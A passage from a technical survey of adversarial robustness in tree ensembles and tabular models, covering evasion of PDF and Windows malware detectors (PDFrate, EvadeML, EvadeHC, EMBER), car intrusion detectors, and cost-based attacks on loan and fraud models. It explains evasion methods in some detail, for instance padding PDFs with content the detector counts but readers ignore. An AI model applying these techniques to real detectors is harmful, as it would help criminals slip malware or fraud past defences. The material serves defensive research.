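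Part of that robustness may come from predicting the majority class for most inputs, which Gerlach and colleagues warn is an easy way to look robust. A model that gives every payment the majority label can't be evaded, and its accuracy equals that class's share of the data. How brittle the ordinary models were also varied by dataset. On census data, an ordinary forest's accuracy fell only from 85% to 84% under changes of 0.0033.

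### Hardening against one distance can weaken a model against others

Kantchelian and colleagues had tried a different remedy in 2016, which they called adversarial boosting. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to make the current model as wrong as possible. That is too few pixels to make a 2 look like a 6. They added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels, trained the next tree, and replaced the altered images with new ones for the next round.

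The trees needed a depth of 6 instead of 4 to reach an acceptable error rate. The final model had a test error of 0.20%, making one fewer mistake than the ordinary boosted model. It appeared harder to evade than even the support vector machine under L0, but it was significantly easier to evade than the ordinary boosted trees under L1, L2 and L∞.

The losses in robustness under L1, L2 and L∞ are better established than the gain under L0. The solver could not finish on the hardened model, so all of that model's distances are upper bounds. Under L1, L2 and L∞, these bounds were lower than the ordinary model's exact distances, so the hardened model's true distances must be lower too. Under L0, the bound was higher than the ordinary model's exact distance, but a longer search might have found smaller evasions.

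The training examples probably explain the mixed result. They changed a few pixels by any amount, so the model learned not to depend on just a few of them. Nothing in the training discouraged thresholds that many pixels could cross with a tiny change. In Wang and colleagues' tests on stumps, training against L∞ changes likewise gave little protection against L0 changes. However, training against L∞ changes improved L2 robustness on five of the six datasets in the table above.

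### Comparisons on tabular data

Exact distances like these are hard to obtain for neural networks. Gerlach and colleagues note that exact verification is generally possible for tree ensembles but not for state-of-the-art networks. Comparisons between the two therefore usually report each model's accuracy under some attack, and the result depends on the attack. The choice of attack can even change which of two tree ensembles looks more robust. In the phishing tests by Rajhans and Khawarev, boosted trees looked more robust than a random forest under ZOO and far less robust under Square Attack.

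Newer comparisons include tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which are transformers trained on large numbers of mostly synthetic tables. To classify a new record, they take a set of labelled examples, called the context, as input and need no further training.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) compared two tabular foundation models with five neural networks, a random forest and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Their attack, CAA, first follows the model's gradient, then runs a genetic search that mutates and combines candidate inputs. Both stages are designed to produce inputs that obey the dataset's rules. The gradient stage doesn't work on trees, so the researchers used only the genetic search against the random forest and XGBoost.

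The table gives the percentage of positive examples that each model recognised before and after the attack.

| Model | Attack | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | search | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | search | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG (network) | gradient + search | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| VIME (network) | gradient + search | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
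| TabTransformer (network) | gradient + search | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| RLN (network) | gradient + search | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| TabNet (network) | gradient + search | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation) | gradient + search | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation) | gradient + search | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

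XGBoost was more robust than four of the five networks on the credit data, three on the phishing data and one on the intensive-care data. Its results were close to those of the foundation models. The networks differed from one another much more than a typical network differed from XGBoost. STG, a network that learns which features to ignore, was the most robust model on all three datasets, while TabNet was among the weakest.

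The attack probably missed many evasions of the trees, so these results are weaker evidence against the 2016 ranking than they seem. Djilani and colleagues also tested each model on inputs they had altered to fool the others. On the credit data, inputs altered to fool the VIME network reduced the random forest to 6.5%, whereas the direct attack had left it at 27.5%. The forest therefore ranked second on that dataset because the direct attack was weak. STG's lead held up better, since no transferred attack on the credit data brought it below 59.8%.

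The search also missed some evasions of the foundation models. The table's figures come from 100 iterations, but on the phishing data, extending the search from 50 to 200 iterations more than halved the remaining accuracy. Using gradients alone would have overstated robustness even more. On the same data, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy under the gradient stage alone, more than any other model that could be tested this way, but only 20.2% after the search.

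Djilani and colleagues then hardened the networks and the foundation models, but not the trees. On the credit data, training on altered inputs raised TabTransformer from 5.6% to 69.9% under attack. Replacing examples in TabPFNv2's context with altered versions raised that model from 9.0% to 41.2%. A comparison between these figures and those of ordinary XGBoost would reflect differences in training more than differences in model type. Hardening can also fail. Even without an attack, the hardened STG recognised only 16.7% of the positive credit examples, and the hardened TabNet recognised none.

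*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024), a much larger benchmark, used the same attack to test over 200 models. It covers deep networks, so it can't show how trees compare.

### The same attack on every model

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) avoided the mismatch between attacks by using the same method on XGBoost, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. For each model, they trained a small neural network to imitate its predicted probabilities, attacked that network with projected gradient descent, and tried the altered inputs on the original model. They also tested random noise of the same maximum size to see how much of the damage came from the direction of the attack's changes to the inputs.

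The tests used two network-intrusion datasets, with 2,000 labelled examples and 1,000 test examples in each of five runs. The table shows the largest gap between the share of correct predictions that the attack changed and the share that noise changed. Gaps are in percentage points, and budgets are in standard deviations.

| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 38.5 (budget 0.30) | 52.0 (budget 0.10) |
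| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 (budget 0.20) | 54.3 (budget 0.30) |
| TabICL | 35.1 (budget 0.05) | 51.4 (budget 0.50) |

The largest gaps between the attack and random noise are similar for all three models, but they occur at different budgets. On N-BaIoT, XGBoost's gap peaked at a budget of 0.10, where a small change in the right direction had a large effect. On CIC-IDS2017, TabICL's gap peaked at the smallest budget of the three. At a budget of 0.50 on that dataset, random noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did, so the small gap there is a sign of general fragility rather than robustness.

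XGBoost was also sensitive to noise. On N-BaIoT, random noise of up to half a standard deviation changed 26.1% of its correct predictions, and the attack changed 64.7%. The altered inputs did not have to follow the rules of real network traffic, so these figures measure how brittle the models are to changes in their input features, not how easily someone could evade them in practice.

The same attack may not be equally strong on every model. The imitation agreed with the real model on about 98% to 99% of unaltered examples, but its decision boundary may not match the trees' thresholds. LT-Attack or an exact solver would avoid this problem and could show that XGBoost is more brittle than it appears in these tests.

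Foundation models have a further weakness that ordinary evasion tests do not measure. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson et al., 2026) found that TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote among similar examples in its context. An attacker who can change the labels of the most influential examples can therefore corrupt its predictions without touching the record being classified. A trained tree ensemble doesn't use labelled examples to make predictions, so an attacker would have to change the labels before training.

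## Evading PDF, malware and intrusion detectors built on trees

The attacks described so far produce a vector of numbers, but an attacker who wants to get a malicious PDF past a filter needs a file that opens and still does harm. Let φ be the program that turns a file e into its feature vector φ(e). A feature-space attack looks for a vector x′ near φ(e) that the model misclassifies. A problem-space attack looks for a file e′ that does the same harm as e and whose features φ(e′) the model misclassifies. Finding x′ doesn't give the attacker e′, because there may be no file with those features, or only harmless ones.

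Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, ran a gradient-based attack on the features of a 2,726-byte malicious PDF. The attack produced a vector with a file size of −426,760 and a format version of −4. The vector also gave the author's name a length of zero, but counted two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters in it. The closest real file they could build had 26,782 bytes and an author's name of 11 characters.

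Distance in feature space is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that an attacker can add a lot of content to a file without affecting what it does, whereas one small deletion may disable it. A proof that no vector within ε of the original changes the class covers every real file whose features stay within that distance, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

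### PDFrate and what the attacker knows

The best-studied case is PDFrate, an online service that scored any PDF a user submitted. It used a random forest of 1,000 trees with 202 features, which included the author's name, the dates in the file, and the number and position of structural keywords. The score was the share of trees that voted "malicious", and researchers usually take 0.5 as the threshold. PDFrate's developers, Smutz and Stavrou, trained the model on 5,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious files from the public archive Contagio, and documented 135 of the features.

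PDFrate searched a file's raw bytes for patterns instead of parsing the file as a PDF reader does. An attacker could therefore add content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers ignored. This let Šrndić and Laskov set 35 features to almost any value and increase another 33, together about a third of PDFrate's features.

The study compared four attackers, who all knew the documented features but differed in whether they also had the training data, the learning algorithm, both or neither. Each attacker started from the same 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate scored at 100%. In the mimicry attack, the attacker made 30 versions of each malicious file, each with feature values copied from a different harmless file, and submitted only the version that did best on a local model. The other attack trained a support vector machine as a substitute and followed its gradient towards regions where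 harmless files are common.

An attacker who knew only the features lowered the median score to about 42% with mimicry and 34% with the gradient attack. An attacker who also knew the training data and the algorithm lowered it only to 28%. In every case except mimicry by the least informed attacker, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%. Keeping the algorithm and training data secret would therefore have given PDFrate very little protection once its features were public.

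Having PDFrate's original training data did help the attacker predict its scores. A local forest trained on other data gave the altered files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. When the local forest was trained on the original data, its median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%.

The sample was small because Šrndić and Laskov didn't want to burden a live service, but the 100 files came from PDFrate's own training data, which should have made evasion harder. The more important limitation is that the attack depended on a shortcut in how PDFrate read files. A developer could fix the shortcut without changing the forest, and the added content is easy to spot for anyone who knows to look for it.

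### A search that tests every file

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) presents EvadeML, a tool that does not rely on this flaw. It uses genetic programming, which makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps the most promising. The changes delete, insert or replace parts of a malicious PDF, using new parts from harmless files. A sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) then opens each variant in a real PDF reader and checks whether it makes the same network requests as the original. Variants that don't are ranked last, and EvadeML ranks the rest by the detector's score. Each generation has 48 variants, and a search lasts at most 20 generations.

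Šrndić and Laskov had checked their files with Wepawet, an analysis service. Xu and colleagues found Wepawet inadequate for checking randomly changed files, because it can recognise malicious code in a file without confirming that a PDF reader would execute the code.

Only 500 of the 10,980 malicious PDFs in the Contagio archive passed Xu and colleagues' stricter test. Most of the rest failed in the sandbox, where only 1,414 of 9,688 files showed any network activity. Xu and colleagues argue that excluding these files doesn't bias the result, since a malware author can easily build a test for one particular program.

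EvadeML evaded an open-source copy of PDFrate with all 500 files. This took less than six days on one desktop computer, or about 16 minutes per file, and most of that time was spent running the sandbox. The average is low partly because EvadeML reuses series of changes that worked on earlier files. A single change was enough for 155 files, while the hardest 100 needed 48 to 354 changes each.

One file shows why evasion was so easy. Its score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, and the most influential feature was the number of fonts. Malware authors rarely include text, so most malicious files in the training data had no fonts. The font count is a good predictor on old malware, but it has nothing to do with the harm a file does. PDFrate's count of JavaScript keywords has a similar weakness, since an attacker could lower it without affecting the code.

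These changes were large in feature space. In the same file, the number of fonts rose from 0 to 70, the number of objects from 11 to 230 and the size from 36,028 to 503,739 bytes. A proof of robustness within a small radius would have given no protection against this attack.

Xu and colleagues also attacked Hidost, a support vector machine that uses the structure of a PDF and was designed to resist evasion. They reported evading it with all 500 files. For 388 of these, the variants that fooled Hidost also fooled PDFrate, but only two files had variants made to fool PDFrate that also fooled Hidost. The Hidost results need some caution because Tong and colleagues later found that EvadeML's code had evaluated Hidost on the wrong feature vectors. With the error fixed, EvadeML evaded the same version of Hidost with 84 of 100 test files.

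### When the detector only accepts or rejects

EvadeML relies on the detector's score, and Xu and colleagues thought hiding it might make their approach infeasible. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, showed that hiding the score would not be enough to prevent evasion. Their method, EvadeHC, is a hard-label attack for real files. It uses a tool that makes random changes, a sandbox that reports whether the file is still malicious, and a detector that returns only "accept" or "reject".

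EvadeHC applies a series of random changes to a malicious file and counts how many it takes for the file to stop being malicious and how many for the detector to accept it. If the file stops being malicious after four changes and the detector accepts it after six, the series has failed with a gap of two. If another series leads to acceptance after three changes and the file stays malicious until the fifth, the version after three changes is an evasion. Until it finds one, EvadeHC uses the gap in place of the missing score and continues from partway along those series with the smallest gaps.

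Dang and colleagues assume that further random changes will not make a broken file work again, or make the detector reject a file it has already accepted. EvadeHC can then use binary search to find where the file stops working and where the detector starts accepting it, instead of testing every version.

On the same 500 files, EvadeHC evaded both PDFrate and Hidost every time. Most files needed at most 494 queries to PDFrate, and the hardest needed up to 786. The sandbox tests took longer. Most files needed at most 1,237 of them, at about 45 seconds each. Running 1,237 tests would take about 15 hours on one virtual machine, but Dang and colleagues had 216. Against Hidost, EvadeHC took five minutes per file on average, compared with 6.7 hours for a simple random search.

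Dang and colleagues then lowered PDFrate's threshold, so that the detector rejected more files, and allowed 2,500 queries per file. EvadeHC still succeeded with every file at a threshold of 0.45, but its success rate fell to 68% at 0.40 and 35% at 0.35. EvadeML's search, which still had the scores but could not reuse earlier series of changes, succeeded with 26% of files at 0.35. Dang and colleagues suggest that EvadeHC did better because it also measures how close a file is to losing its function.

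According to PDFrate's developers, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gives about the same accuracy on ordinary files, so a stricter threshold within that range could help against evasion with little loss of accuracy. The tests don't show how much of the gain would remain if attackers could make more queries. A defender could also look for hundreds of similar files from one source, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can run the whole search offline.

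### Does hardening in feature space protect against real files?

Most of the robust training methods in earlier sections, and nearly all the verifiers, assume an attacker who changes features directly. PDFrate's developers had tried a defence based on the same assumption. They simulated an attacker who gives the most important features random values typical of harmless files, and altered some malicious training examples in the same way.

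Šrndić and Laskov repeated this with ten features. The attack greatly reduced the forest's accuracy in feature space but had little effect with real files, because they could change only five of the ten features, and each change altered others. Training on the simulated attack protected the forest against that attack, but accuracy under their own mimicry attack stayed below 10%. Accuracy recovered only when they trained the forest on mimicry examples.

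Tong and colleagues tested the question more thoroughly. They hardened each detector in two ways, once on real files from EvadeML and once on feature vectors, and then attacked it with EvadeML. The feature-space attacker looks for the vector x that minimises

Q(x) = f(x) + λ‖x − xM‖²

where f is the detector's score, xM is the original malicious vector, and λ sets how much a change costs. The search improves one randomly chosen feature at a time and restarts from several points. The defender adds the resulting vectors to the training data, retrains, and repeats until the attack finds nothing new or a set number of rounds has passed.

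The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files with which EvadeML failed.

| Detector | Ordinary | Hardened on real files | Hardened in feature space | Feature space, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, early version (6,087 features) | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, later version (961 features) | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate features, numerical (135) | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
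| PDFrate features, yes-or-no (135) | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Feature-space hardening left a large gap on both versions of Hidost but none on PDFrate's features. Most surprisingly, replacing each number with "zero" or "not zero" defeated EvadeML without any hardening (bottom row). An attacker gains nothing by raising a count from 5 to 50 if the detector records only whether the count is zero.

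The last column uses what Tong and colleagues call conserved features, which an attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the malicious function. One example is the presence of the element that launches an embedded script. They found only eight conserved features in the early version of Hidost, seven in the later one and four among PDFrate's yes-or-no features. Most of the gap closed when they barred the simulated attacker from changing these features. Without this rule, the detector probably trains partly on evasions that no working file could produce.

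A detector that used only the eight conserved features also withstood EvadeML completely, but it made too many errors on ordinary files. At a 4% false positive rate, it missed 11% of malicious files. Conserved features are therefore more useful for constraining the simulated attacker than as a detector's only inputs.

The ranking changed when Tong and colleagues tried other attacks. Most of the yes-or-no detectors that had resisted EvadeML after training on its files failed every time against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add. The detectors hardened with conserved features resisted it every time. Tong and colleagues ran MalGAN on feature vectors, reasoning that anyone could add the corresponding parts to a PDF. Another attack, which hid keywords from PDFrate's feature extractor, succeeded with about 70% of the files against the numerical detector trained on EvadeML's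 output and with none against the one hardened in feature space.

Training on one real attack, even a strong one, can thus give narrower protection than feature-space hardening, which trains on an abstract attacker with a few realistic limits. But on PDFrate's numerical features, feature-space hardening lowered the AUC on ordinary files from above 99.9% to slightly below 99%, and most of the loss came at low false-alarm rates, where a filter has to operate.

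All these detectors were support vector machines, including the ones with PDFrate's features, so the percentages may not hold for forests. The method also applies to forests, since retraining works with any kind of model. An exact solver for trees can also hold the conserved features fixed, which makes the problem easier to solve. But Tong and colleagues define conserved features only for yes-or-no values, and many of the features that tree ensembles use are counts or sizes.

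### Boosted trees for Windows malware

Research on Windows programs centres on EMBER, a 2018 dataset of 1.1 million files with a detector built from boosted trees. Its features, extracted without running the program, include header fields, imported functions, section sizes, and statistics of the file's bytes and text. The original model caught more than 98.2% of malicious files with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

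Several tools automatically alter malicious programs until a detector accepts them, using changes designed to preserve the programs' behaviour. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) summarises the results of these tools. Gym-malware, an early tool that learns by trial and error, evaded its target with 10% to 24% of files, only about two percentage points more than random changes. In a later comparison by MalwareTotal's developers, two older tools evaded EMBER with 74% and 77% of files, while MalwareTotal evaded it with 98.67%.

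Attacks that evade EMBER do not always evade other detectors. The tool AMG evaded EMBER with 53.84% of files, but the same strategy evaded MalConv, a neural network, with only 11.41%, and commercial antivirus products with 2.31% on average. Random changes evaded the antivirus products more often, at 11.65%. AMG's strategy apparently relied on weaknesses specific to EMBER's trees. MalwareTotal, which can also attack commercial products directly, evaded two of them with 92.63% and 98.52% of files.

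Košťál and Jureček ran five such tools on a large collection of real malware and kept at most one altered version of each file. EMBER missed 98.35% of the 44,347 altered files in one set and 92.20% of the 33,596 in another. These rates overstate the effect of the attacks, because EMBER had detected only 42.1% and 73.4% of the original malware. If the altered sets contain the same shares of originally detected files, and the other files stayed undetected, the tools succeeded on about 96% and 89% of the files that EMBER had originally detected. Both sets also exclude any original for which no tool produced an altered version.

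Detection rates are low even on unaltered files, so a defender who uses an old model may miss more malware because of ordinary changes in malware than because of deliberate evasion. *EMBER2024* partly addresses this with 3.2 million newer files, collected between September 2023 and December 2024. It also includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal missed at first. Its boosted-tree detector does substantially worse on these files than on the ordinary test set. The files got past real defences, but their creators were not necessarily targeting boosted trees, so the challenge set does not measure how well the detector withstands a targeted attack.

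Altered files can also weaken a detector if they enter its training data with the wrong label. Košťál and Jureček added enough of these mislabeled files to one training set to make up 0.5% of it, and the share of altered malware that the retrained detector missed rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A defender who hardens a model by training it on altered files therefore has to be sure they are labeled correctly.

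For Android apps, Tong and colleagues describe an attack on a neural network. The attack only adds features that don't interfere with the rest of the app. A tree verifier could impose the same limit by letting yes-or-no features change from "no" to "yes" but not back.

### Intrusion detection in networks and cars

Many tests of intrusion detectors change the features in traffic records rather than the traffic itself. Rajhans and Khawarev used phishing data whose features have only two or three possible values, but their attacks could shift each feature by a fraction. No real web address has a yes-or-no feature equal to 0.9, yet that value still changes the result if a tree's threshold is 0.95. In one of their intrusion datasets, they replaced protocol names with numbers, so an attack could produce a value halfway between two protocols. An attacker on a real network might therefore be unable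 to reproduce the low accuracies they found under Square Attack.

Zaro's exact search, which stayed within such limits, found intrusion detectors much harder to evade. The two studies used different data and budgets, but the limits probably explain part of the difference.

*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tests attacks on intrusion detectors in cars, using inputs that are closer to valid ones. A car's electronic control units exchange short messages over a Controller Area Network (CAN), which cannot verify the sender. The detectors classify each message by its eight data bytes. Hossain and Moriano compared a single decision tree, a random forest, extra trees (a forest with more randomly chosen splits), XGBoost and a neural network on about 1.55 million recorded messages, 49,663 of them malicious. The attacker could change each byte by at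 most 1 or 5, had to keep it a whole number between 0 and 255, and could not change the message's identifier or length.

The attacks made all five detectors miss significantly more malicious messages, though extra trees were the most robust. Hossain and Moriano computed the changes from the gradient of a neural network, then tested the altered messages on the trees. The trees' results therefore measure how well attacks transfer, and a search that used the trees' own thresholds might have found many more evasions. The altered messages are valid on the vehicle's network, but Hossain and Moriano don't claim that they still have the intended effect. For example, changing the bytes of a message that forces a false speed reading may change the speed shown.

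The precomputed regions that Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's detector uses to flag evasions also lie in feature space, so some may contain no traffic that an attacker could really produce. This matters less for detection, because an empty region raises no alarms, but anyone using the regions to measure the model's vulnerability would have to exclude the empty ones.

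## Attacks on tabular data under real-world constraints and costs

A fraudster who fills in a form sets some of the model's features directly, without rebuilding a file, but Lp distances are still a poor measure of the effort involved. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether changing an Android phone to an iPhone is. Neither question has a clear answer, and a fraudster who can get a $2,000 payment through doesn't need the change to be imperceptible.

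Columns in a table have different units, and rescaling them doesn't make changes comparable, because it may treat a year of age as equal to $2,000 of income. Nobody can change their date of birth, and the age of an account can only increase. Coding categories as yes-or-no columns puts them all equally far apart, even if one switch takes a click and another takes a new bank card. Columns also depend on one another, so declaring a higher income on a loan application also changes the loan-to-income ratio. Researchers were already measuring evasion by its cost in 2005, but according to Kireev and colleagues, the field largely dropped this approach after the discovery of adversarial images.

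### A loan application

Suppose five decision stumps all vote to refuse a loan application. Age runs from 20 to 70 and income from zero to $100,000, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The costs of changing features follow Kireev and colleagues' estimates for home loans, except that the applicant's age cannot be changed.

| Column | Current value | Vote changes if | Scaled change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
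| Age | 29 | above 30 | 0.02 | impossible |
| Credit score | 0.48 | above 0.50 | 0.02 | $10,000 |
| Income | $38,000 | above $40,000 | 0.02 | $2,000 |
| Owns a car | no | yes | 1 | $100 |
| Has a work phone | no | yes | 1 | $10 |

The applicant needs three votes. The smallest L∞ attack moves age, credit score and income by just over 0.02 each, but the applicant cannot add a year to their age. The credit score doesn't move in small steps either. One way to raise it is "piggybacking", or paying someone with a good record to share their credit. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal averages the applicant's score with a perfect 1.0, so a single deal raises it from 0.48 to 0.74.

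The cheapest feasible attack is to get a work phone, temporarily put someone else's car in the applicant's name, and pay for $2,000 of extra income. It costs $2,110 and has an L∞ distance of 1, about 50 times r*.

The distance can also make a model look safer than it is. If the model used only the car and the phone, r* would be 1, the largest possible value, but an evasion would cost $110.

### Rules with a price

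One alternative is to list what the attacker can do. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *Treant*, describe an attacker by a budget K and a set of rules of the form

[a, b] → [δl, δu], for feature f at price k

Each rule lets the attacker add any amount between δl and δu to feature f if f lies between a and b, and uses k units of the attacker's budget. The attacker can apply the rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out. One rule for a credit-default dataset lowers the September bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars if the bill is between 20,000 and 500,000, and uses 10 units. With a budget of 60, the attacker can apply this rule six times and lower a bill of 100,000 to 76,000.

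Calzavara and colleagues could try every relevant attack because, for each rule, they needed only one value from each interval between the ensemble's thresholds. On wine-quality data, an attacker with half of the largest budget cut the AUC of ordinary boosted trees by 26% to 41% and that of a random forest by 16% to 28%.

Treant, their training method, chooses each split by its worst-case error under these rules. It also addresses a problem with building trees one split at a time, which is that a new split can increase the error under attack. They illustrate this with seven training points and an attacker who can move one feature by up to 1. An ordinary stump has a squared error of 2, or 5 under attack. Choosing the leaf values for the worst case reduces the error under attack to 3.7. A further split, even on a feature that the attacker cannot change, raises it to 3.75, because the attacker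 now does more damage by leaving one of the points alone. Treant constrains the new leaf values so that the attacker gains nothing by changing strategy, and the error under attack falls to 3.

The table shows the AUC under the strongest attack, with each model trained for that same budget.

| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Robust splits (Chen et al., 2019) | Treant forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
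| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

On the credit data, a model that always predicts "no default" is right for 78% of customers, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance. Under attack, Treant was right for 80.9% of customers, only slightly more than that model. Adversarial boosting (77.7%) and robust splits (75.9%) did no better than always predicting "no default".

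Rules can also define the attacker that a verifier checks a tree against. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) translates the tree into a program and accepts any attacker that can be written as a program. In its example, an attacker uses 5 of its budget of 10 to change the input (6, 8) to (5, 8), which flips the tree's prediction.

### Different prices for raising and lowering a feature

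Listing all combinations of rules during training is slow. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, a different team from the one behind the merging verifier, use a simpler description. For each feature j, an expert sets how far an attacker could plausibly lower it (lj) and raise it (hj), which gives the interval

[xj − lj, xj + hj]

They tested this on 25 features of links posted on Twitter, some of them spam. The expert assigns every change to one of four cost classes, from negligible to high, and lower-cost changes get wider intervals. A spammer can post fewer tweets at negligible cost, but posting many more has a medium cost because it looks suspicious. Shortening the geographic distance that a chain of redirects covers has a high cost because the spammer would need to buy servers close together.

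The training algorithm again scores each split by the worst case an attacker can cause. If the attacker can raise feature j by at most hj and lower it by at most lj, only points within hj below the threshold or lj above it can cross. The algorithm assigns these points one at a time to whichever side gives the split a worse score.

To measure the result, the team gave Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program a new objective:

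minimise Σ (wj⁺ · increase in feature j + wj⁻ · decrease in feature j)

Changes that cost more have larger weights. The table shows some of the boosted models, with weights of 1 for negligible cost, 2 for low and 4 for medium, and with high-cost changes ruled out.

| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Cost-aware, narrowest intervals | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
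| Cost-aware, next narrowest | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, widest intervals | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |
| L∞, radius 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| L∞, radius 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| L∞, radius 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |

Chen and colleagues highlight the model with an evasion cost of 0.106, which is 10.6 times that of the ordinary model. The model with the narrowest intervals looks like a better choice for a spam filter, because it keeps most of that gain and halves the false positives. Chen and colleagues also conclude that cost-aware training protects better than L∞ training. This holds at similar accuracy, but the two L∞ models with larger radii have the highest evasion costs in the table. Those two models wrongly flag 7% and 12% of harmless links, which is too many for most filters.

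Wider intervals did not reliably give more protection, so a defender has to try several widths. Part of the gain over the ordinary model may come from model size, since the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth up to 8 and the others had 150 trees of depth up to 24.

### Budgets set by the attacker's gain

Separate intervals let the attacker change every feature at once for free, whereas a real attacker has to pay for all the changes together. Kireev and colleagues therefore add up the costs and compare the total with what the attacker stands to gain. If g(x) is the gain and c(x, x′) the cost of turning x into x′, the attack's utility is g(x) − c(x, x′). An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ goes ahead only if

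c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

If the loan applicant expects to gain $5,000 and wants to keep at least $1,000 of it, the budget is $4,000, and the $2,110 attack is worthwhile. If the applicant expects to gain only $3,000, the budget is $2,000 and the attack is too expensive.

Their search needs only the model's score. At each step it changes the feature that improves the score most per dollar. In the loan example it would change the phone, then the car, then the income, which is the cheapest route. In their experiments, the median attack cost the same as the cheapest possible one and the average attack cost 1.8 times as much, but a few cost over 100 times as much. For a tree ensemble, the integer program could avoid these outliers, because it accepts any cost that is a sum of costs for individual features.

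In the fraud data, the attacker could change the type of device ($0.10), the email domain ($0.20) and the type of payment card ($20). With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded on 45% of transactions, averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network TabNet. That budget didn't cover changing the card, so each successful attack needed at most 30 cents of changes. Against XGBoost and TabNet, attackers who attacked only when it was profitable earned up to about $200 per successful attack.

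The attacker's gain matters more for Twitter bots, where the attacker buys older accounts, likes and retweets. With a budget of $1,000 per account, the attack succeeded on 80% of accounts. The success rate fell to 22% when the budget for each account was its value to the attacker, estimated from its number of followers, so most of the evasions possible with $1,000 would have lost money.

The average profits of $400,000 to $600,000 per home loan application are less believable. Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as gain, which is reasonable only if the applicant never intends to repay.

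The defences were tested only on TabNet. Training against a fixed budget treats all records as equally valuable, and on the loan data it sometimes increased the attacker's profit. Training against a budget that depends on the gain worked better when the attacker cared about profit, and about as well otherwise.

A cruder defence, which also works for trees, is to drop every feature the attacker can change. On the Twitter data, this reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more elaborate defence was unnecessary. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the fraud data and from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing, on the loan data.

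### Searches that keep to the rules of the data

Assigning costs to changes does not ensure that the altered record is consistent. Kireev and colleagues avoided the issue by choosing features that do not depend on one another. CAA, the attack that Djilani and colleagues used in their 2025 comparison, handles dependencies. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes how CAA turns each consistency rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule. For example, "minimum ≤ mean" can become max(0, minimum − mean). CAA's gradient attacks and its genetic search, MOEVA, all search for records that the model misclassifies and that have low penalties. A checker accepts only records whose penalties are all zero.

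*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) tests a later version on five neural-network designs and four datasets. Simonetto's benchmark, TabularBench, adds seven defences adapted from computer vision and trains its networks with and without large amounts of synthetic data. Neither tests trees, but Djilani and colleagues' results for XGBoost and the random forest showed that MOEVA also works on them.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) presents defences for neural networks and trees on categorical data against attackers with a financial budget. It reports better results than earlier methods.

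| Work | Attacks on trees | Defences for trees |
|---|---|---|
| Calzavara and colleagues (Treant) | yes | yes |
| Chen and colleagues (cost-aware training) | yes | yes |
| Kireev and colleagues | yes | no |
| *Universal Robust Embeddings* | yes | yes |
| *Constrained Adaptive Attack* | no | no |
| Simonetto (TabularBench) | no | no |
| Djilani and colleagues | yes | no |

### Robustness on a different test set

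Even with a realistic attacker, a robustness score describes only the records in the test set. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) describe a small tree that classifies nine of ten points correctly and is robust on seven. When the points are shifted slightly, the tree still classifies nine correctly but is robust on only four, because more points now lie near a threshold.

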